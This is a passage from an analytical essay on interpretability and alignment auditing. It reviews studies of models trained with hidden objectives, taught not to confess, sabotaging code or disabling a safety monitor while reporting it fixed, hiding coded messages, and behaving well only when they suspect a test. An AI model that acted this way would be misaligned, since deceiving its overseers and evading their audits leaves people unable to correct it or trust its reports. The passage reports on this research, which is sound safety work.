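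Model diffing finds only what training changed. If the original model already deceived users and fine-tuning didn't change that, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. Even a complete list of changes wouldn't show which ones the developers intended.

### Who vouches for the trusted data

Anomaly detection starts with people choosing trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues point out that users must trust the computation behind each example as well as its output. This is difficult, because people can usually check only the output. Johnston and colleagues knew which rule their models should be following because they had trained them to follow it. A company with an ordinary chatbot doesn't have that knowledge, and would need other evidence that a kind answer to a grieving user didn't come from an attempt to manipulate her. A human-blind interpreter would find this harder still, because it could check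 a set of sums but couldn't tell whether the answer was kind.

Harmless novelty can also cause false alarms. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever new defence against a thief looks as abnormal as tampering with the camera. Christiano considers this a more serious source of false alarms than reasons that are rare in the trusted data. Keenan and colleagues' method is also sensitive to novelty. When they gave pictures of house numbers to a model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, the house numbers formed their own groups, far from everything else. Detecting such pictures may be useful, but they are not malicious.

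Christiano suggests a way round this that uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is there, its presence explains both readings, whether nobody tried to steal it or the new defence worked. If someone has tampered with both sensors, the diamond's presence is no longer the shared explanation. A mathematician might be able to find the shared explanation without knowing what a diamond is, but someone has to choose two sensors that both depend on what people care about. Christiano had mostly set the idea aside until ARC had a better definition of an explanation.

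Misconduct that is already in the trusted data is the hardest to catch, because the detector learns to treat it as normal. A little contamination may not matter much. Keenan and colleagues report that their method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger they wanted to detect. But if a chatbot flatters users in most of its trusted conversations, a detector would be more likely to flag a blunt answer than a flattering one.

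A deceptive model could be an even harder case. Christiano imagines a model that wants as many paperclips as possible. It makes honest predictions during training because it expects this to help it survive, and later makes false ones to help a robot rebellion. He hopes that the two behaviours involve different mechanisms, since the model's answers vary only with its beliefs during training, but later also vary with its strategy. But one could also say that the model makes both kinds of prediction for the same reason, to produce as many paperclips as possible. As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether two computations count as the same depends on how detailed the description is. The mathematics doesn't determine which level of detail to use, and a method that used the wrong one would classify the false predictions as normal.

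## Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

In a blind audit, investigators receive a model that may have a hidden flaw, and the researchers who trained it keep the answer secret until the investigators have reported. The investigators start without examples of the concept they are looking for, which a probe would need, or examples of trusted behaviour, which an anomaly detector would need. Blind audits therefore test the whole investigation, from deciding where to look to explaining what has gone wrong.

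### A model trained to exploit its reward model

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that has learned to score responses as humans would. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can get high scores by exploiting them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test that Samuel Marks and colleagues built around this risk.

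The researchers invented 52 mistakes, or biases, that reward models might have. One was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* mentions another, a preference for variable names in a style that Python programmers don't normally use. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described all 52 biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

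The model also exploited the other five. Chocolate and variable names have nothing in common except the claim that reward models score them highly, so this is good evidence that the model had learned the general objective of scoring well with reward models, not just 47 separate habits. At first it readily admitted this when asked, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour, which made the objective hidden.

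### How four teams investigated it

Four teams of researchers examined the model without knowing how it had been trained. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher with SAEs | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
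| Second team with SAEs | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| Team without SAEs | Weights and training data | 10 | Yes |
| Team limited to conversation | Neither | More than 70 | No |

The teams that used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the fastest and the slowest of the three winners, so SAEs don't explain the differences in time. Access to the training data seems to have mattered more. All three winning teams found the small set of documents about the biases, and could then get the full list of biases by reading those documents or questioning the model. But the losing team had neither the training data nor the weights, so we can't tell from the game which it needed more. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the performance of four teams.

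The fastest researcher gave the model short texts that described the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, and looked at which SAE features became active. One of these features responded to training documents about the biases of reward models. Computing which features were active was arithmetic, but a person had to choose concerning behaviours as the subject of the prompt, then read the documents and recognise that they could explain why the model put chocolate in an omelette.

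Researchers can also choose features without using any words. One search in the study kept features that were active on more than 90% of Assistant tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. An objective that affects responses on every subject might well be detectable there. Another method ranks features by their causal effect on an odd response. An interpreter with access only to numbers could run both searches, but it would get only a list of feature numbers. To identify the objective, the researchers had to read the passages that activated those features.

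The team without SAEs had to rely on the model's answers and the training data, and nearly everything it could do with these involved reading. According to Anthropic, the teams' tactics included cataloguing the model's odd responses and asking it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the beginning of an answer for the model to continue, which sometimes led it to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Someone who can read a slip like that gets an idea of what to search for in the training data.

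One team failed to find the model's hidden objective after more than 70 hours, even though it could read everything the model wrote and knew as much about people as the other teams did. An interpreter can therefore have plenty of human knowledge and still lack the evidence it needs.

### Whether the features did more than a text search

Anthropic later found a simpler explanation for the fastest team's success. The researcher's prompt and the key documents were both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Semantic search ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query. With the same prompt as the query, it found the documents equally well without using the audited model.

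In reply, Anthropic points to a case where semantic search fails. Searching the training data with the text of the chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. But the researchers found SAE features for the biases of reward models, as well as features for cooking, that were active while the model wrote the recipe. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

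The omelette experiment is good evidence that features can connect a behaviour to documents on an unrelated subject. It is weaker evidence that auditors would make the connection, because the researchers already knew which features to look for. Anthropic says its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability helps in practice.

The omelette example is also a favourable case for a human-blind interpreter. The interpreter couldn't run the semantic search, which depends on a model of what words mean. But it could measure how much each feature raises the probability of the token for chocolate, and list the training documents in which the strongest features are most active. It would need either to be told that the chocolate was odd or to notice that an earlier version of the model used the token much less often in the same place.

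The interpreter's list would also contain cookery books. To remove them, it could repeat the procedure for other behaviours that had become more common, such as the strange variable names, and keep only the features that contributed to every behaviour. Features for cooking should not affect Python code, so they would be dropped. The interpreter might then be able to hand over the right documents without knowing what they were about. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if the same features contributed to many of the behaviours.

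### An open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found such a feature. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and released the model so that others could practise on it. Two questioning techniques that had exposed the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts almost never worked on the replica.

The SAE in the original audit was trained on data that included the documents about biases. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard SAE that was not trained on those documents. They added up each feature's activation on the Assistant token over all the prompts in one of their datasets, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, was active exactly where the model exploited a bias. It activated when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote numbers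 with needless decimals, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It also activated on the documents that described these biases.

Sorting by total activation requires no knowledge of people, but only someone who knew the list of biases could easily recognise what the film and the decimals had in common. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the list, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

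The feature's ordinary meaning might even have led such a team to dismiss it. In the original Llama, it responds mostly to chemistry and technology, though also to text about machine learning, so an auditor who saw a label about chemistry could reasonably have moved on. An interpreter that ignored labels would have been more likely to notice the useful fact that the same feature is active in many unrelated responses and in one group of training documents.

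### Auditing by AI agents

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced them with a language model that could talk to the target, search its training data and inspect its SAE features. This agent solved the original game in 13% of its runs. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Semantic search and interpretability tools were both key to winning. However, the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so these results may overstate how well it would do on a new one.

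Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, criticism of AI regulation, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. They taught each behaviour to Llama in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. According to their summary, the stricter method cut confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

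The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It had 16 runs per model with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any guess described the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool, which means it used only the target model's inputs and outputs and didn't look inside it. A second language model wrote many varied prompts, and the tool returned all the target's outputs for the investigator to read. The next two tools worked on the same principle and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat, so much of the gain came from testing the target in more situations.

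SAEs gave little benefit overall. The tool ran the target on 50 general prompts and kept the 50 most active features at each token, without using their names. A language model then read the names, discarded features that were only about syntax, and dropped any position whose features had no common theme. Human concepts therefore shaped the list before the investigator saw it. This filtering makes a long list easier to read, but it relies on names that may have little to do with what a feature does after further training, as with feature 30277.

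The SAEs did help with some models. With chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's criticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs when features about regulation and AI governance guided its questions, in 14 with activation oracles, which describe activations in sentences, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. In another model, the features clearly pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model was writing the expected results into its solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the hypothesis.

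Steering models towards honesty, with a direction built from one honest and one deceptive response, lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, and no tool beat chat there by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine the model's internals improved success on average in the easiest group but slightly reduced it under the stricter training. Even the hardest models may be unrealistically easy to audit,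 because fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in the activations.

Most of the 14 behaviours can be defined only in terms of human life. A preference for Russia's interests, for example, is a pattern in what a text recommends, and different texts can express it with different tokens. A human-blind interpreter might notice two of the behaviours from token numbers alone. One model becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, so the frequencies of its tokens should drift. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output as numerical codes for letters, but only when it believes that it is writing training data. The investigator could read, but it still mistook the growing enthusiasm for sycophancy after seeing summaries that described the enthusiasm directly.

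### Three saboteurs and two innocent models

Anthropic uses its existing models to help build new ones, so a model that tried to sabotage the company would have many opportunities. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual audit would detect such a model. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of the company and trained three copies on examples of sabotage, such as deleting data or breaking code. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide from auditors. Two other models without sabotage training served as controls.

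An automated auditor put each model through simulated situations and scored the transcripts. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results without knowing which model was which. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each control.

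The automated auditor had usually recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this information when it combined them. Suppose five of an audit's 2,100 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest score 2. The average rises only from 2.00 to 2.02, which is too small a difference to notice. The written summary had the same weakness. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the auditor had rated as bizarre. Treutlein and colleagues add that the scores alone would have been enough if the controls had behaved as well as the public version of Sonnet 4.5, which scored much lower for misalignment.

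In one transcript, a user asks a saboteur to repair a monitoring program that keeps running out of memory. The model replaces two lists of search patterns with empty lists and reports that the program is fixed. Someone who knew only mathematics and programming could see that the program no longer searched for anything, and find that suspicious. But they would need some understanding of language to recognize that the deleted patterns were phrases suggesting deception or an attempt to avoid being shut down, and that the model had therefore disabled a safety monitor.

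Another saboteur refuses to release a model without permission, as a well-behaved model would, so it would have passed a test that looked only at its action. But in its written reasoning, it mentions a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considers that refusing might build trust for later.

These saboteurs were easier to catch than a careful one would be, because they sometimes wrote down their intentions and some sabotaged code unrelated to Anthropic. The auditors also didn't need to examine the models' internals, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether interpretability would expose a model that hid its intentions better.

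### Interpretability in audits of new models

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report Anthropic published with the model, describes how researchers used interpretability to find out whether the model behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. They looked for SAE features that had become more active on the test transcripts during training, and many of these concerned fake or suspicious content. They also built directions from contrasting prompts. When they suppressed some of these representations, the model misbehaved more often.

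The SAE search selected features by how much they had grown, which requires only subtraction, while the contrasting prompts required people who knew what a test looks like. Both methods led to the finding that part of the model's good behaviour seemed to depend on its suspicion that someone was testing it, which changed how much the researchers could conclude from the tests.

For its 2026 models, Anthropic used a newer method that turns activations directly into text. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the method consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces

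loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

As with an SAE, the loss contains no human concepts. It can be low even if the explanations make no sense. For example, the verbalizer could write "apple" for one group of activations and "seven" for another, and the reconstructor could learn this code even though neither word had anything to do with the activations. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. They therefore trained both parts first on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty that keeps the explanations readable. After this first stage, the reconstructor could recover about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations from the explanations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

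So the human language comes from the starting point, and the numerical objective then improves the explanations without anyone labelling an activation. A human-blind interpreter could calculate the reconstruction error, but it couldn't tell a good explanation from a private code. Lower error also doesn't always mean more useful explanations. Reconstruction keeps improving as training continues, but *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training can make the explanations worse for some auditing tasks. The tasks in the paper included detecting when a hint had misled a model and when a model had silently made something up.

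Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new version of the game with the hidden reward-model objective. This time the AI investigator had no access to the training data, which addresses the main objection to the 2025 result, that a text search could find the relevant documents. The investigator discovered the objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the new method and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. It still failed in at least 85% of runs, and the model's objective was artificial.

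The explanations can also be wrong. One wrongly described a text as containing a phrase about a white jacket. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check a claim about the text by rereading it, but a claim about the model's motives is much harder to check.

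Because each explanation takes hundreds of tokens to write, auditors also have to choose which positions to explain. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used 4.7 million explanations to compare ways of choosing positions. A program that used only the structure of a chat usually chose better positions than methods based on signals from the model's computation. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the positions was almost as likely as explaining all of them to produce an explanation that mentioned the threat. An interpreter that couldn't read the chat could still choose positions from its structure, but couldn't judge which explanations were about a threat.

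The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of the method leading to a practical discovery. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. The explanations suggested that the model kept representing the user as someone whose first language was not English. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word did not seem to be the cause. These findings led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

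A human-blind interpreter could have done much of the search for a cause without knowing any of these languages. It could have found that certain groups of tokens appeared in answers to prompts that never contained them, and traced the features responsible to training examples with the same mismatch. It might have found the same faulty examples this way, though it would not have known that the groups were languages or that the model had formed a false belief about the user.

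Other explanations suggested thoughts that the models didn't write. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the explanations showed signs in 16% of cases that Claude thought it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations.

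No one can check these percentages directly, because no one knows what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the measure changed when it should. When they rewrote the test situations to be more realistic, the explanations mentioned testing less often. To do this, they had to know what would make a situation seem realistic.

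## Whether structure alone can reveal meaning

In many of the audits, an interpreter with access only to the numbers might have found the right features or documents without knowing what they were about. There is a short argument that no analysis of the weights alone, however good, could supply that knowledge.

### Renumbering the vocabulary

The argument has four steps.

1. A language model receives and returns token numbers. The table that links these numbers to words is not part of the weights.
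2. Anyone can shuffle the numbers, then reorder the rows of the embedding matrix and the columns of the output matrix to match. The weights in between stay the same, and so does the model's behaviour, apart from the new numbers.
3. An interpreter who has only the weights can therefore learn only what stays true under every numbering.
4. Which word a number stands for does not stay true, so the weights can't reveal it.

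If P is the matrix that carries out the shuffle, the second step is

new embedding = P · old embedding

new unembedding = old unembedding · Pᵀ

In a simple example, a model with a four-word vocabulary has learned two phrases, "hot summer" and "cold winter". Each of its vectors has two numbers. One inner layer doubles the first number and triples the second, and the output matrix then uses the first as the score for "summer" and the second as the score for "winter".

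| Word | Old number | New number | Embedding | After the inner layer | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1 | 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | summer |
| cold | 2 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | winter |
| summer | 3 | 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no preference |
| winter | 4 | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no preference |

Before the shuffle, the model follows token 1 with token 3. Afterwards, it follows token 3 with token 4. Both times it continues "hot" with "summer", and the intermediate vectors are (1, 0) and (2, 0). An interpreter could study either version and find that one token predicts a second with a score of 2, while a third predicts a fourth with a score of 3. This finding holds however the tokens are numbered, but the claim that token 1 means "hot" is true only before the shuffle.

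In practice the numbering can give something away, because many tokenizers assign low numbers to common fragments. A random shuffle removes this clue.

Ignoring the numbers and identifying each token by its role wouldn't reveal which word it stands for, because the weights would fit equally well if the two phrases were "salt water" and "red wine". Even if the interpreter knew which four words the model uses, the weights wouldn't rule out any of the 24 ways to assign them to the tokens.

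### Newman's objection to Russell

Philosophers have had a similar argument. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we learn from physics about the world's structure, meaning how things are related, but not what the things are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that someone who knew only this structure would know almost nothing, because one can define a relation that gives the required structure to any collection with the right number of members.

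Parenthood links a grandmother to a mother and the mother to a daughter. We can give three cups the same structure by defining a relation that holds only from the red cup to the blue one and from the blue one to the green one. So if we know only that three things stand in some relation with this structure, we know little more than that there are three things. To learn more, we have to know which relation it is.

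An interpreter of a language model is in a slightly better position because it knows that the output scores reflect which token tends to come next in the training text. That relation is real, unlike the one we invented for the cups. The interpreter can therefore learn a great deal about the order of the tokens, but it still needs something to connect that order with heat or the seasons.

### Several explanations of one network

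The meaning of a network's computation can be as uncertain as that of its tokens. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Suppose a unit's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. The unit computes AND if "high" means true, but OR if "high" means false, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Contrast-consistent search has the same difficulty in telling "yes" from "no".

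Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the one we have predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it. Such an explanation may be enough for the permutation networks, where three teams disagreed about the algorithm, but it is less reassuring when the two interpretations differ over whether the model believes or disbelieves a statement.

### Why one map may fit another in only one way

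The best reply to the renumbering argument is that relations among real concepts are very uneven. Suppose the interpreter obtains a second table, which somebody else made by counting English phrases and which includes the words. In this table "hot summer" scores 2.1 and "cold winter" scores 2.8. The interpreter can try each way of assigning the words and add up the squared differences between the tables:

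mismatch = Σ_ij (X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j))²

X is the table from the model, Y is the table with words, and π is the proposed assignment. The correct assignment has a mismatch of (2 − 2.1)² + (3 − 2.8)² = 0.05. Swapping the two phrases gives (2 − 2.8)² + (3 − 2.1)² = 1.45, and the other 22 assignments all give more than 8. The interpreter can therefore label all four tokens without being told what any of them means.

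This works only because the phrases have different scores. If both scored 2 in the model, swapping them would fit equally well. A perfect symmetry is unlikely with thousands of words, and adding concepts seems to help. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a survey by Ramidi and Scharp (2026), describes work by Roads and Love in which the correct matching of text with images or audio stood out more clearly as the number of concepts grew.

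The reply doesn't refute the renumbering argument, because the words came from the second table and not from the weights. But it does mean that an interpreter with a good enough map of the same concepts from somewhere else doesn't need a dictionary for this particular model.

### Matching pictures with words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether structure alone can reveal meaning in vision and language models. They averaged a vision model's vectors for all the pictures in a class, such as cats or airplanes, and a language model's vectors for several sentences that name the class. In both models, cats should be closer to dogs than to airplanes. They then looked for the assignment of names to picture classes that best preserved these distances, which is a quadratic assignment problem.

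Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all. DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, gave the best results, with 80% accuracy on one set of ten classes and 100% on another, where random guessing would get 10%. In one comparison, methods that found the best-fitting assignment got every class right, while two standard methods that often stopped at a locally good one got only 34% and 38% right.

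Accuracy fell as the groups of classes grew, even though Schnaus and colleagues had selected groups that the two models represented similarly, which required knowing the correct pairs. Averaging by class also requires somebody to have sorted the pictures. When the researchers let an algorithm cluster the pictures instead, the best combination of models classified 51.1% of them correctly. They also expect trouble with concepts that appear in only one of the two media, such as freedom of speech, which is hard to photograph.

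### Translating between text encoders

A text encoder turns a passage into one vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Vectors from different encoders usually can't be compared directly. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate vectors between two encoders without training on any passage encoded by both.

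It trains a translator to meet several requirements at once. A second network, whose task is to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, should fail. Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original. Passages whose vectors were close together before translation should stay close. Removing any one of the main requirements reduced the results to near chance.

For each pair of ordinary text encoders, vec2vec matched 82% to 100% of passages correctly, choosing among 8,192 candidates each time. Its translators had learned from Wikipedia-style text, and their accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair.

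These figures come from the best of several training runs, because training was unstable. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) reran vec2vec on ten pairs of text encoders and found an average error of 0.41. Error here is the share of candidates that rank above the correct one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their own method had an error of 0.0000 on the same task, so the shared structure was there and vec2vec often failed to find it. An interpreter without any correct pairs would also have trouble telling which run was best.

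Jha and colleagues assume that the user knows the hidden passages are English text and has a working encoder for English. That is reasonable for someone who has stolen a database, but it rules out an interpreter who doesn't know human concepts.

### Coarse matches between images and captions

Schnaus and colleagues called their 2026 method GeoWarP and also used it to match single images with captions. It first divides each set of vectors into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by the distances between their centres. It does this repeatedly with different samples and averages the results to get a rough alignment. It then alternates between two steps, pairing each image with the closest available caption and finding the rotation W that brings the pairs closest together:

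total distance = Σ_i ‖W · x_i − y_π(i)‖²

Here x_i is an image vector and y_π(i) is the caption vector paired with it.

GeoWarP's average error across 21 combinations of vision and language models was 0.154, which means that about 1,540 of 10,000 captions would rank above the right one. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, has an error of 0.0006, or about six captions in 10,000. GeoWarP's matches usually had the right kind of scene or object but the wrong details. They were still better than chance, with an error of 0.236, when the images and captions came from different datasets and had no true pairs.

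Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found many failures that the average doesn't show. GeoWarP failed in 68 of 105 runs, where failure meant an error above 0.05. They then gave the same images to seven vision models and the same captions to three language models. Because they knew which vectors came from the same image or caption, they could combine the vision models into one space and the language models into another. Matching these two spaces succeeded in every run and reduced the average error from 0.146 to 0.010. Each model distorts the relations among concepts in its own way, and combining several seems to reduce the distortion.

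The same method worked even better between two languages. Yin and colleagues used English and Chinese sentences from separate halves of a collection of TED talks. In one run, the method found the right Chinese translation for 89.5% of the English sentences, compared with 92.9% for a map fitted to known translations. An interpreter that already understood one human language might therefore learn much of another from structure alone.

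### When the best fit is wrong

The reply to the renumbering argument assumes that the best fit is the correct one. Yin and colleagues found a clear exception when they tried to match radiology images with their descriptions. Both their own method and GeoWarP performed at about chance. The vectors contained a usable correspondence, since a map fitted to the true pairs had an error of 0.15. But the score that the methods try to maximize was higher for the wrong maps than for the map fitted to the true pairs, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

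How well two spaces can be matched depends strongly on how similar they are. Across pairs of representations from fields such as medicine, astronomy and neuroscience, Schnaus and colleagues found that a standard measure of similarity explained 69% of the variation in error. However, calculating this measure requires true pairs, and the researchers say nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

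Yin and colleagues partly solve this by checking whether other pairs of models support the same matches. On everyday images, this check distinguished failed maps from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.873 for the methods' own score. It also correctly found almost no support for the radiology maps. But the level of agreement that indicates success varies between image collections, and a threshold chosen on one collection wrongly rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another.

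### Whether a single feature has a meaning

All these methods identify a concept by its relations to other concepts. Holism about meaning is the stronger claim that such relations give a word its meaning. Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that language models seem to work this way. A word's coordinates differ between models, and researchers treat two models as representing its meaning the same way if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

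Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggest an alternative, in which "king" might get its meaning from a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader, each of which means something by itself. If this is right, an interpreter could learn the features one at a time and work out the words from them, without a map of the whole language.

A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) ability to rebuild a model's activations from its features is not enough to show that those features are parts of what the activations mean. Grindrod compares it to printing every English word on its own sheet and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, so one could rebuild all the words from a smaller stock of columns, but nobody would think the columns were parts of the words' meanings.

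The features also do not look like simple units of meaning. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick* in which the narrator describes himself "growing grim", four features contribute noticeably to the model's representation of "growing". They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The first contributes the most, but a feature for forms of "grow" hardly explains "growing" in simpler terms. A random sample of features from another model included ones for air conditioning systems and aviation regulations. Grindrod notes that the largest SAEs have tens of millions of features, far more than there are words to explain.

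The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older objection. If the meaning of "red" consists of "colour" and something else, then the something else should be a possible meaning without "colour". But whatever distinguishes red from other colours already specifies a colour, so including "colour" adds nothing to the meaning.

Grindrod concludes that holism survives, provided that the features are countable. The instability of SAEs also supports holism, because a direction that appears in one training run but not the next is a poor candidate for a basic unit of meaning. The case against the many features that do reappear is weaker, and some of them may well have fairly self-contained meanings.

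If features have meanings of their own, an interpreter that doesn't know the human concepts must still find out what those meanings are. The numbers a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives its features don't help, because they are as arbitrary as the token numbers in a vocabulary. If features have meaning only as parts of a whole, the interpreter needs another whole to compare them with.

### Where the second map comes from

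In every experiment that recovered words, the second map was built from material that people had produced. Jha and colleagues used an encoder for English, and the other teams used captions, class names or transcripts of talks. Even a vision model trained without captions has learned from photographs of things that people chose to photograph.

Ramidi and Scharp argue that this could explain part of the agreement between models. They reject the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that models are converging on a shared picture of reality. They take "reality" here to mean reality at its most fundamental. "Dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, including words for serpents and monsters, although dragons don't exist. "Hot" raises a different problem, because the same water feels cold to a hand you have just warmed and hot to one you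 have just cooled. An interpreter who knew physics would have a scale of temperatures on its map, but nothing that corresponded to "hot".

Such an interpreter might be able to draw its own second map from science, though none of these studies tested this. It might begin with numbers, whose regular geometry it could hope to recognize in the activations. If it could then read numbers in sequences of tokens, it might guess that an unknown token that often appears near 79 and 1,064 is the word for gold, which has atomic number 79 and melts at 1,064 °C. If the interpreter used a different temperature scale, it could work out the conversion from the melting points of a few other metals. Each substance it identified would make the next one easier to identify.

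Knowing a few correct pairs in advance can help a great deal in matching two maps. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Aho and colleagues gave a program the matching word and image for about 21 concepts. The program then matched two new words with two new images correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 20 or fewer known pairs, Schnaus and colleagues' method had an error 14 to 28 times lower than the best rival method. But in both cases two complete maps already existed, and the known pairs only helped to line them up. Known pairs would not fill in what a map leaves out, so knowing where gold belongs on a map drawn from chemistry would not add weddings to it.

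The closest test is discouraging even for chemistry. Yin and colleagues tried to match representations of molecules with written text about them, which is roughly what an interpreter with a scientific map would have to do. Their method's error was 0.524, slightly worse than chance, while a mapping fitted to the true pairs had an error of 0.056. As with radiology, the wrong mappings scored better. The method started with no known matches, so an interpreter that had already identified gold and a few dozen other substances might do better.

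Biology would help the interpreter identify a few more words, since it covers hunger, injury, parents and offspring. A word such as "promise" is much harder to identify. The interpreter could describe its relations to thousands of other tokens, and a holist might accept a complete description of this kind as knowledge of what the word means. But science would have identified few of those tokens. The interpreter would have to guess the meanings of the rest from their relations to one another, and an early mistake could lead to a whole set of wrong meanings that still fit together.

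## What an interpreter would learn about people

An interpreter that guessed even some of these meanings correctly would know something about people. If it kept learning more from the language model it was studying, it would gradually lose the safety advantage that Hubinger saw in an AI confined to science and mathematics.

### What language models contain about people

Chatbots adapt their answers to the person typing, and some of the information they use is easy to find. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for it in Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class. After each user's last message, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activation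 at its last token. The best probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of the conversations held out of training.

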